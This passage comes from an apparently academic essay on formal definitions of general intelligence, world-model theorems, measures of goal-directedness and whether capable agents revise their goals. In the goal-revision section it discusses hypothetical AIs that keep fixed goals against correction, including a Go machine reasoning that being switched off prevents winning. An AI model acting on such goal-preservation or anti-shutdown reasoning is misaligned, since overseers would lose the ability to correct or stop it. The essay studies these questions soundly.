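The word "incapacitated" can overstate the loss. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it can't destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would lose a great deal of ability if it lost all access to danger, since even a pen can be dangerous. That is plausible for a robot that can move freely around a city, but less so for software whose operators keep good backups.

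The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action with nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. Removing this assumption doesn't help the known agents, including Inq, because they try everything anyway.

Much of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, avoids the problem by assuming that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. This is reasonable for many games, but it rules out the irreversible mistakes that a surgeon or a pilot must avoid.

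Another option is to give up the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with a safe action that gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky one that gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 after that. The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming. Trying the risky action at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the expected value of another attempt is below 0.46, so it stops trying. AIXI can stop exploring for similar reasons, so it is not asymptotically optimal, but stopping may keep it from being destroyed.

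The paper's own proposal, an agent called Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the mentor's help. This guarantee is much weaker, and Mentee is only as safe as its mentor.

### Many goals in one environment

The best-known theorem about agents with many goals also assumes that mistakes are reversible. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed, vary the goal, and ask whether an agent could become good at a wide range of goals without learning how its world works.

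Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. If it takes action *a* in state *s*, the next state is *s*′ with a fixed probability P. The agent has at least two actions, and the environment is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model is a set of estimates of all these probabilities.

The simplest goals are to reach a state or take an action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals combine several of these into a sequence or offer a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for example, might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

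The agent is deterministic and goal-conditioned. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues call δ the failure rate, but it is a worst-case regret, given as a proportion. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time.

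They prove that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can calculate an estimate of each transition probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and goals up to depth 101, the limit is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, when δ is zero. When δ is 0.5, meaning the agent only has to be half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent, the limit rises to 0.1.

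The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that pulling a lever in a certain room rings a bell with an unknown probability P. We offer the agent two options:

- Start with action *a*, then pull the lever 50 times and get at most *k* rings.
- Start with action *b*, then pull the lever 50 times and get more than *k* rings.

The agent's first action commits it to one option. If *k* is very low, a competent agent usually has to start with *b*, and if *k* is very high, it has to start with *a*. We can raise *k* one step at a time to find where the agent switches from *b* to *a*. An optimal agent switches at the median number of rings, which is within one of 50P, so a switch at *k* = 15 means P is close to 0.3. An agent with a higher failure rate may switch a little too early or too late.

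Each pull counts as two sub-goals, one for returning to the lever and pulling it and one for the result, so 50 pulls plus the first action make a goal of depth 101. The environment can't contain traps, because the agent must be able to return to the lever every time.

The formula is quite loose in this example because it has to hold for every probability and depth. Calculating the binomial probabilities directly for 50 pulls and P = 0.5 shows that an agent with δ = 0 must change at exactly 25, which gives no error. With δ = 0.5 it can change anywhere from 23 to 27, so the error is at most 0.04.

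The theorem is sound, but a policy can contain a model without using it. For example, an enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would meet the low-regret condition. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have shown only that the information is in the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) adds that the goals in the proof require the agent to tell which of two events is more likely if it moves at random, not to move around intelligently. This is closer to forecasting than to skilled action.

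The theorem still implies that training an agent to do well on long goals is at least as hard as learning the relevant probabilities, because somebody or something must have learned them for the agent to succeed. Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can be reliable over long horizons in a domain too complicated to model. This limit, like the limit of 0.05 in the lamp world, applies to agents of every kind.

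### Testing the theorem

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training, then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

| Depth setting for the goals | Mean error after 500 steps of training | Mean error after 10,000 steps |
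|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped much more with the well-trained agents. This makes sense, because testing a poorly trained agent on deeper goals mostly reveals its mistakes more precisely.

Every agent also had a regret of 1 on some goals, meaning that it had no chance of achieving something the best agent could achieve. The theorem guarantees nothing about such agents, yet the estimates were good on average, which suggests that low average regret may be enough in practice. However, the researchers had built the agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to exist, but it doesn't test whether agents built without one develop their own.

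In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) gives a theoretical basis for using averages by proving that an agent must have a predictive model to achieve low average regret over a suitable distribution of tasks. His proof turns prediction into a series of bets between two outcomes, since an agent that often bets on the wrong one can't have low regret. The proof also covers agents that act randomly and agents that see only part of their environment. Agents with this partial view need something like a memory of what they believe about the hidden part.

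*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* also extends the original theorem to random policies and partially observed environments. Estimates of the transition probabilities are less accurate for random policies, because an agent can mix two strategies without having learned exactly which is better. If every state looks the same to the agent, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

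The original theorem is about agents that have already learned their environment, but G follows the same rule under both wirings, so its policy contains no information about which one it faces. If we fix the wiring as crossed and ask G to light lamp A with its first press, it always fails, although success is possible. Its failure rate is 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. G learns the wiring from the first press, and from then on the information is in its history. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies what the memory of such agents must contain, given that they have to work out their situation from their own experience.

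The same paper describes an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that varies the environment instead of the goal. If an agent has low regret across a wide enough range of interventions on its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model. Handling these interventions takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose a fan and a light always come on together. An agent can plan for any goal involving them without knowing whether the fan's circuit powers the light or the reverse, unless someone disconnects one of them.

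### Why immediate goals reveal so little

The world-model theorem does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals, such as reaching a given state at the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for all such goals, its policy places no limits on the probability of any single transition.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of two coins to toss, and its goal is heads. If it is optimal and chooses the left coin, we know that the left coin is at least as likely to land heads as the right one. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1. Whichever coin the agent chooses, the probabilities could also be equal, at any value, since either choice would then be optimal. The either-or goals avoid this problem by comparing a transition's probability with a threshold instead of with the probability for another action.

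Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with immediate goals don't need a world model. That is true if a world model has to include the probabilities, but these agents still need to know which action is best. In the lamp world, an agent that always lights the target lamp on its first press must follow a different rule under each wiring, so its policy rules out one of the wirings. If we allow for switches that work only some of the time, the policy still puts no limits on any single probability.

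### World models in pieces

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, so a guarantee that covers every goal up to a certain depth may be unrealistic. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a guarantee is impossible and proposes checking one transition at a time.

Their impossibility argument is that small errors compound. If an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best agent to achieve some goal, we can ask it to achieve that goal 69 times in a row, returning to the start each time. Its chance of success relative to the best agent's is then 0.99 to the power of 69, just under half. With enough repetitions this ratio will fall below any fixed standard, so they conclude that only a perfect agent could meet such a standard at every depth.

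The proof covers only agents that choose actions from the current state and the goal, with no memory of what they have done. Such an agent fails much sooner on a goal that requires it to return to the same state twice and take a different action each time, because it always does the same thing there. The argument also assumes that the agent makes the same error when the goal is part of a longer one. An agent with a memory could fall 1 per cent short on one goal and be optimal on all the others, including the 69-fold version. The proposition therefore doesn't rule out the agents that Richens and colleagues describe, which can use their whole history, although repeated errors do add up in practice.

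The constructive part of the paper is more useful. For each transition, Lu and colleagues use either-or goals that compare exactly *r* successes with exactly *r* + 1. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is δ, which must be below 0.5, the error in the estimate is at most

1 / (2(*m* + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

where *m* is the number of trials. Their theorem describes this number as the goal depth, but in the proof *m* trials require a depth of 2*m* + 1, so depth 101 again means 50 trials. The table compares the two formulas for P = 0.5 at that depth. The last column gives the largest possible error by direct calculation with the original "at most *k*" goals.

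| Failure rate δ | Richens and colleagues' formula | Lu and colleagues' formula | Direct calculation, original goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.071 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.091 | 0.549 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.100 | does not apply | 0.04 |

The new formula is much better for agents that are close to optimal and much worse for the rest. More trials don't solve this, because the second term doesn't depend on the number of trials, while the older limit keeps shrinking as trials are added. The direct calculation also suggests that the older formula was loose, rather than that the original goals were uninformative. However, P = 0.5 is a convenient case because half of 50 is a whole number.

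The more important change is that the agent has to do well only on goals that concern the transition in question. It can do badly on other goals and still have a certified piece of a world model. Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze with 625 cells. The agent took near-optimal routes to a key and a door placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when the targets were a pen and paper placed at uncertified ones.

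The certificate has two limitations. The algorithm needs the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, to check the agent's choices against. An auditor can therefore use it to test an agent in a familiar environment, but not to discover new facts about that environment. The algorithm also checks only the agent's first action for each goal, so an agent that started correctly and then did nothing would pass.

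Outside the certified pieces, we can infer much less from behaviour. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, we can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. They add that they can't tell whether an agent fails because its model is wrong or because it plans badly. An agent might also fail because it has a private goal, like F's.

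## What counts as goal-directed optimisation, and may the goal change?

To attribute F's failures to its private goal, we need to say what it takes for an agent to have a goal and optimise for it. Writers on AI use "optimiser" in at least four senses, and a system can fit any one of them without fitting the others.

### Four meanings of "optimiser"

The optimiser in arguments about paperclips maximises one fixed private goal. F does too, since it tries to light lamp A whatever the display shows.

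In reinforcement learning, an optimiser usually maximises whatever reward the environment gives, as AIXI does. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) quotes the field's "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. Suppose an agent W can see its score after each press of a switch. It ignores the display, presses the left switch first and changes to the other if it gets no reward. W has no lasting preference for either lamp.

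A goal-conditioned agent such as G optimises for a goal that it receives as an input. This input usually matches the reward, but the misleading display shows B when lighting lamp A earns the reward. G then keeps lighting lamp B and earns almost nothing, while W soon finds out which lamp earns the reward.

People also call a system an optimiser because it came from a training process that optimises some objective. For example, training with straight wiring and a display that always shows A could produce L, the program described earlier that always presses the left switch. With crossed wiring, L lights lamp B at every step, whatever the display or the reward.

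| Agent | Fixed private goal | Whatever earns reward | Goal given as input | Product of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, written by hand | yes | no | no | no |
| W, written by hand | no | yes | no | no |
| G, written by hand | no | no | yes | no |
| L, found by training | no | no | no | yes |

Language models are optimisers in the last sense, but we can't infer from this what they pursue. In goal misgeneralisation, a trained system pursues something its trainers did not intend. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that researchers typically describe this as a mismatch between the utility function the system learned and the intended one. L also fails after training, but it is hard to say that it learned any goal about the lamps.

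Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a less artificial example in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They told OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a grid maze. When they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The trained model takes its goal from the prompt but doesn't reliably maximise it, so a proof about fixed-goal optimisers would not automatically apply to it.

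### Every policy maximises something

If the utility function is unrestricted, every agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Defining an optimiser as any agent that does this therefore only appears to unite the four meanings.

Take any deterministic policy π, and define the utility of a history *h* as

U(*h*) = 1 if every action in *h* is the one π would have taken, and 0 otherwise.

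An agent that follows π gets the maximum utility, 1, in every environment, so π maximises expected utility. Any policy that departs from π with positive probability gets 0 with that probability, so it has lower expected utility.

L, for example, maximises a utility function that gives 1 for pressing the left switch at every step. Even R, which presses at random, maximises a utility function that gives 1 for every history. But no utility function makes R strictly better than every alternative, because R's expected utility is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, and at least one of those does at least as well as the average.

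The construction matters for coherence arguments, which show that agents with inconsistent preferences can suffer a certain loss. Someone who would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for juice and a third to swap juice for tea can end up with the original tea and three pence less. An agent that avoids all such inconsistencies acts as if it maximises expected utility. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this doesn't make the agent goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Even the person who paid to get the same tea back might be maximising utility, if they enjoy swapping drinks.

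AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches, but argues that there is pressure towards pursuing goals. Training could supply such pressure, since a process that scores agents by their results will tend to remove those that lose resources by trading in circles. This claim is about which agents are likely to exist, so it doesn't follow from the definition of a utility function.

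A comment on the online post *agi will have learnt utility functions* distinguishes a goal, which is part of the agent's own picture of the world, from a utility function, which is an observer's description of how the agent behaves. The proof supplies such a description for every policy, but it doesn't show that any agent has a goal.

### What the usual restrictions leave out

One repair is to allow only simple utility functions, or to penalise complicated ones. This excludes an agent that follows a long list of presses with no pattern, since its utility function has to contain the list. It doesn't exclude L, because "press left" is about as simple as a goal can be. It also excludes or penalises agents with complicated goals, which may include people, and it brings back the problem of choosing a language for measuring simplicity.

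We also can't use simplicity to infer what an agent wants if we don't know how rational it is. F behaves exactly like an agent that wants lamp A off and always makes the worst possible choice, and the two descriptions are about equally short. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general and that watching the agent's behaviour cannot solve it.

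Another repair is to define utility over outcomes instead of whole histories of actions. In the lamp world, we could give each lamp a value and add up the values over the 10 steps. L is then optimal under both wirings only if the lamps have equal value, in which case every agent is optimal. If we require the lamps to differ in value, L no longer counts as an optimiser, but F still does.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that a restriction of this kind rules out some sets of optimal policies. In its model, a policy that combines choices from optimal policies is also optimal. For example, if going left in both of two rooms is optimal, and so is going right in both, then going left in one and right in the other must be optimal too. So no permitted utility function can make only the first two policies optimal.

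Defining goals only by outcomes leaves out goals that concern how a result comes about. A Go player may want to win by playing well and not by bribing the opponent, although the final board could look the same. We can add the bribe to the description of the outcome, but if we keep adding such details, we eventually get back to defining goals over whole histories, and then every policy is optimal for some goal.

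We can also name a candidate goal, such as making paperclips, and ask how well the agent's behaviour fits it. This is the most practical fix, since an agent is unlikely to maximise paperclips by accident. But a poor fit shows only that the agent isn't pursuing that goal, and it may be pursuing another that we haven't tested.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. The paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guesses.

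For a candidate utility function, they consider every level of success an agent could have. At each level, they find the policy that is as random as possible while achieving that success, so that it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and its competence. They then choose the policy that best predicts the agent's actions. If *p* is the probability this policy gives to the action the agent takes, and the agent has *n* actions to choose from, then

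MEG = expected value of [log *p* − log(1/*n*)], added up over all decisions.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then about −0.50, against −0.69 for a random guess, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

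We can apply the measure to a lamp world with one press, where the agent knows the wiring and all four tasks are equally likely.

| Candidate goal | F | G | L | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting lamp A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lighting the lamp on the display | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressing the left switch | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |

G appears to have no goal if we consider only which lamp is on, because it lights each lamp half the time. MacDermott and colleagues point out that we have to include the instruction among the variables to see what a goal-conditioned agent is doing. Once we do, G also looks like an agent with one fixed goal, to make the lamp match the display. Whether G's goal is fixed or changing therefore depends on which variables we allow in the definition of a goal.

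L's score is another example of the empty definition. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if we allow enough utility functions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards variables other than the actions, such as the lamps.

MEG also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. F scores 0.69 for lighting lamp B as well, because knowing that F never lights it is enough to predict F's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues mention that putting a minus sign on the scores of agents that do worse than random would fix this.

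They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal while wind blows it towards a cliff. As the agent acted more randomly, its score fell towards zero. Its score for the stated goal also fell when they enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the utility function that best fitted the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if those squares in particular were its goal.

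Doing badly may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore ask how fully an agent uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score possible with its abilities − random score)

In March and April 2025, researchers estimated the abilities of eight language models on small tasks, then combined those tasks into larger ones, such as building a tower from the two tallest blocks. A model could measure a block repeatedly to reduce the error. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most performed worse than their separate abilities allowed. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

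The formula measures commitment only to the goal in the prompt. On the lamp B tasks, F averages 0.05, R averages 0.5 and an agent with F's skill could average 0.95, so F's goal-directedness is −1. On the lamp A tasks it is +1. F is equally single-minded in both cases, but only the +1 score reflects this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover goals a model has acquired in training.

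### Can any such measure be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, and that none can reveal an underlying property of the system.

One of their less troubling examples is a grid with no cheese, where every mouse gets a MEG of zero for pursuing cheese, even one that badly wants it. Such a grid gives us no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese, so zero is sensible if we read the score as a measure of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend.

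The problem of granularity is harder. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or an end to its hunger. We can test some of these by changing the cheese, but we can always describe two goals that differ only in situations we haven't tested. Most measures also treat the agent as acting alone. But if two mice compete, one may move away from the cheese as a bluff, and to interpret the move we need to know what it believes about the other mouse.

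Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple classifiers, each on one of two tasks, then trained another classifier to tell from their weights which task each had learned. It did no better than chance. They conclude that very different internal states can implement the same goal. The result is weak evidence about more sophisticated methods, since it concerns the raw weights of very simple systems.

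Rajcic and Søgaard's argument refutes the idea that a system has a single degree of goal-directedness, independent of how we describe it. The scores still aren't arbitrary, because anyone who calculates MEG correctly for the same environment, variables and candidate goals gets the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions.

Arghal and colleagues respond to this criticism by studying the model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They trained a probe, a small network that reads another network's activity, to reconstruct the maze from the language model's activity. It identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed maze, and so were 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real one. Many apparent mistakes may therefore have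 come from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze, though with only four possible moves, some matches would occur by chance.

This is useful evidence about why the model fails, but it doesn't answer the objection about granularity, because the researchers still chose the goal to test. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the reconstructed one, so the probe was missing something. Changing the activity in a single layer didn't reliably change the model's actions, so it is unclear whether the model was using the information the probe found. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests based on interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one.

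### Does general intelligence include questioning one's goals?

So far, the agent's goal could be hard to identify, but it didn't have to change. Müller and Cannon think that general intelligence requires the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, whereas instrumental intelligence is only the ability to find ways to achieve existing goals. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

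Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays Go. People who fear such a machine assume it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and even that killing everyone would improve its chances, but they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can see that its power supply is relevant to the game would not also see that its goal is open to question.

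The comparison with the general supports less than the argument requires. A general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war. A fixed-goal optimiser can also give up a lesser goal, and a good one often would. The better evidence is that people seem able to revise even their deepest goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see it as pointless. But this shows only that general intelligence is compatible with such revision, not that it requires it.

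Häggström replies by going through the four ways Müller and Cannon think a machine might fail to change its goal. It might be unable to reflect on the goal, able but not inclined to, unwilling to revise it after reflection, or unwilling to act on the revision. He rejects the first because a superintelligence can by definition think about anything we can, and the last because a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect, and defends the third possibility, that it might reflect on its goal and still be unwilling to revise it.

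Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is how many paperclips it expects to make under each. If it expects to make a million by keeping its goal and a thousand by switching, it keeps its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves a formal version of this for agents that foresee how changing themselves would affect their later actions. All their optimal policies are essentially non-modifying.

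Exceptions occur when someone rewards the change itself. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine stops being a paperclip maximiser because adopting the new goal leads to more paperclips.

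Häggström also acknowledges that his argument would fail if three disputed claims about ethics were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Every such agent would then move towards the same moral goal. He doubts this, but admits his defence is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible. He also mentions an intermediate case that Stuart Armstrong suggested, in which intelligent agents could settle on some goals but not others.

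### How the definition settles the dispute

If general intelligence is defined to include a willingness to revise one's final goal for good reasons, then no fixed-goal optimiser has it, because a fixed-goal optimiser never revises its final goal. This proof needs no facts about learning, computing power or the physical world, and it would apply even to a machine that outperformed people at every task. The proof fails if the definition mentions only performance. The disagreement is therefore about whether "general" should cover goal revision.

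The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that stopped making paperclips for this reason would never have had making them as its final goal. Its goal would have been more like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up". If "final goal" is used this way, an agent that changes course for moral reasons is only following a more complicated goal.

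This resembles the proof that every policy maximises something, because a goal that covers whole histories can include any change of mind. Imagine an agent that lights lamp A until it reads a persuasive essay in favour of lamp B, and lamp B afterwards. We can say that the essay changed the agent's goal, or that the agent always had a goal with two stages. The agent presses the same switches under either description. We can distinguish the two only if we restrict what can count as a goal, for example to keeping one particular lamp on.

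### Reasoning about a goal and being moved to change it

Müller and Cannon ask why some thoughts would be "accessible" to a superintelligent Go player and others not. Häggström points out that "accessible" has two senses. A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. Any moral claim that people can consider is weakly accessible to a superintelligence. But greater intelligence can make a claim less accessible in the strong sense, as with the claim that the moon is made of green cheese.

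An agent may even accept a moral claim without changing what it does. A machine could agree that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and keep killing them because its goal is to win at Go. Müller and Cannon trace this possibility to a disagreement between Kant, who thought that moral insight brings the motivation to act on it, and Hume, who denied this. They question whether insight without motivation is possible, and whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. But a paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation, and is still strongly motivated to make paperclips.

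We can't tell whether an agent's goal could change by testing only how well it reasons about goals. If we offered a paperclip maximiser a paperclip for every good argument against making paperclips, it would have reason to write good ones, much as a lawyer can make a strong case for a client without believing it. A definition of general intelligence that requires only the ability to reason about goals therefore doesn't exclude fixed-goal optimisers. To exclude them, it must require that good arguments sometimes change what the agent ultimately pursues.

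## Under which definitions can a clash be stated, and can it then be proved?

If general intelligence includes a willingness to change one's ultimate goals for good reasons, it clashes with fixed goals by definition. The four mathematical accounts of generality don't require this willingness. They measure performance, so whether a fixed goal lowers an agent's score depends on where each account puts the goal.

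### Where each definition puts the goal

Under universal intelligence, the environment sets the goal by determining what earns reward. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, is a reward maximiser. The claim that no reward maximiser is generally intelligent therefore contradicts the definition, unless the pass mark is so high that no agent reaches it. One can still make the weaker claim that, on a real computer, an agent that tries to calculate the best action at every step may run out of time and earn less reward than one that follows simple habits. But that is a weakness of one method of choosing actions, and the agent with simple habits would be the better reward maximiser.

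A clash with a private goal makes more sense, because an agent can want something other than the reward. Legg and Hutter considered an agent with no objective and concluded that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. They also warned that reward-based tests of animals don't separate solving a task from finding out what the task is, because nobody can tell an animal its goal. F complicates such tests further, because it could understand the task, be able to do it and still want something else.

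Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, raises this problem for tests that offer external rewards. In the marshmallow experiment, children get more marshmallows if they wait, but a child who dislikes marshmallows has no reason to wait, however good they are at planning. Similarly, a person playing a puzzle game may sacrifice points for fun, while an AI designed to get a high score won't.

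Under coverage, each task's scoring rule contains the goal, so a clash depends on which tasks are in the distribution. If lamp A is the target in a share *w* of the lamp tasks, and both wirings are equally likely, F's average score is 0.05 + 0.9*w*. That is 0.95, the same as G's score, if lamp A is always the target, and 0.05 if it never is. A fixed goal lowers F's score only if the distribution includes goals F doesn't share. If the evaluator counts what an agent could do instead of what it does, the fixed goal doesn't lower F's score even then.

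Skill-acquisition efficiency doesn't specify the learner's motive, so we have to supply one. If we assume the system writes whichever program best serves its private goal, F never reaches the threshold on lamp B tasks. We also have to decide whether to count those tasks. If we average only over tasks that a system can learn to solve, they are excluded, and F learns the remaining tasks as well as G does. If we include them, F scores zero on them.

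The same gap affects practical tests. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) combines data, time, computing and risk into a single measure, the number of actions a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. Suppose a human needs 10 actions for a level. An AI that could also finish in 10, but takes another 20 to collect blue squares because that is also one of its goals, would score (10/30)², or 11 per cent. An AI that needed 30 actions because it learned slowly would get the same score.

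Under regret, a clash is a lower bound, a proof that every agent of some kind falls short of the best agent by at least a certain amount. One such bound is easy to prove for the agents that Richens and colleagues describe. These agents' goals include taking a particular action now, which the best agent can always do. A deterministic agent that ignores the goal takes the same action whichever one we ask for, so it fails completely on at least one of these goals and has the worst possible failure rate, 1.

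| Definition | Where the goal is | What clash can we state? | Can we prove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | In the environment's reward | One with a private goal; a clash with reward maximisation is contradictory | Yes, for agents that ignore rewards, if rewards can be negative and the weights are symmetric |
| Coverage | In each task's scoring rule | One with goals in the distribution that the agent doesn't share | Yes, for agents that ignore the scored goal, if opposite tasks are equally likely |
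| Skill-acquisition efficiency | In the task's score, with no motive for the learner | None until we add a motive | Depends on the motive and on whether refused tasks count |
| Regret | In the task, or given to the agent as an input | A lower bound on the agent's regret | Yes, for agents that ignore the scored goal, if the tasks include opposite goals |

None of these proofs covers optimisers as such.

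### Pairing each task with its opposite

The simplest proof pairs each task with one that rewards the opposite outcome. The opposite of a task with environment *E* and a scoring rule *U*, which gives scores between 0 and 1, has the same environment and the scoring rule 1 − *U*. The agent may receive a signal, such as the display, that tells it which task it is in.

Suppose the agent ignores that signal and any other sign of which goal counts. It then behaves the same way in both tasks, so every possible episode is equally likely in each. If its expected score on the first task is *S*, its expected score on the opposite task is

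expected value of (1 − *U*) = 1 − *S*

The two scores add up to 1, so their average is 1/2. The average over any number of such pairs is also 1/2, as long as the two tasks in each pair are equally likely.

The lamp tasks form such pairs because exactly one lamp is on at every step. The table also includes L, which always presses the left switch, and W, which ignores the display but changes switches if its first press earns no reward.

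| Agent | Straight wiring, target A + target B | Crossed wiring, target A + target B | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (always wants lamp A) | 1.0 + 0 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 | 0.5 |
| L (always presses left) | 1.0 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1.0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| R (presses at random) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 |
| G (pursues the target shown) | 1.0 + 1.0 = 2 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.95 |
| W (learns from the reward) | 1.0 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9 | 0.95 |

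The same argument limits coverage and regret. If the pass mark is above 1/2, an agent that ignores the scored goal can't pass both tasks in a pair, because its scores would then add up to more than 1. It therefore covers at most half the tasks. In the lamp world, an agent that knows the wiring can score 1 on every task, so the regrets of an agent that ignores the scored goal also add up to 1 on each pair. Its worst-case regret is at least 0.5, ten times the lowest worst-case regret that any agent can achieve.

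These versions also avoid a possible objection to averages. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that universal intelligence assumes we can meaningfully compare performance in different environments and add it up. Someone who rejects that assumption might find an average over lamps, chess and cookery meaningless. Even without that assumption, an agent that ignores the goal can't do well on both a task and its opposite.

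Two goals can clash without being exact opposites. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* calls two goals incompatible if no history achieves both, such as being in Paris and being in Rome at noon on the same day. If an agent behaves the same way whichever of the two goals it is given, its chances of achieving them add up to at most 1. With more goals, each incompatible with the others, the limit on its average chance of success is lower. For example, if exactly one of ten lamps is on at a time, an agent that ignores which lamp is the target has an average success rate of 1/10 across the ten targets.

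### The version for universal intelligence

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, prove a similar result for universal intelligence. They allow punishments, so rewards range from −1 to 1, and they give every environment a "dual" that reverses the sign of all its rewards. The gains and losses of an agent that ignores rewards then cancel out, as they do in Legg and Veness's practical test.

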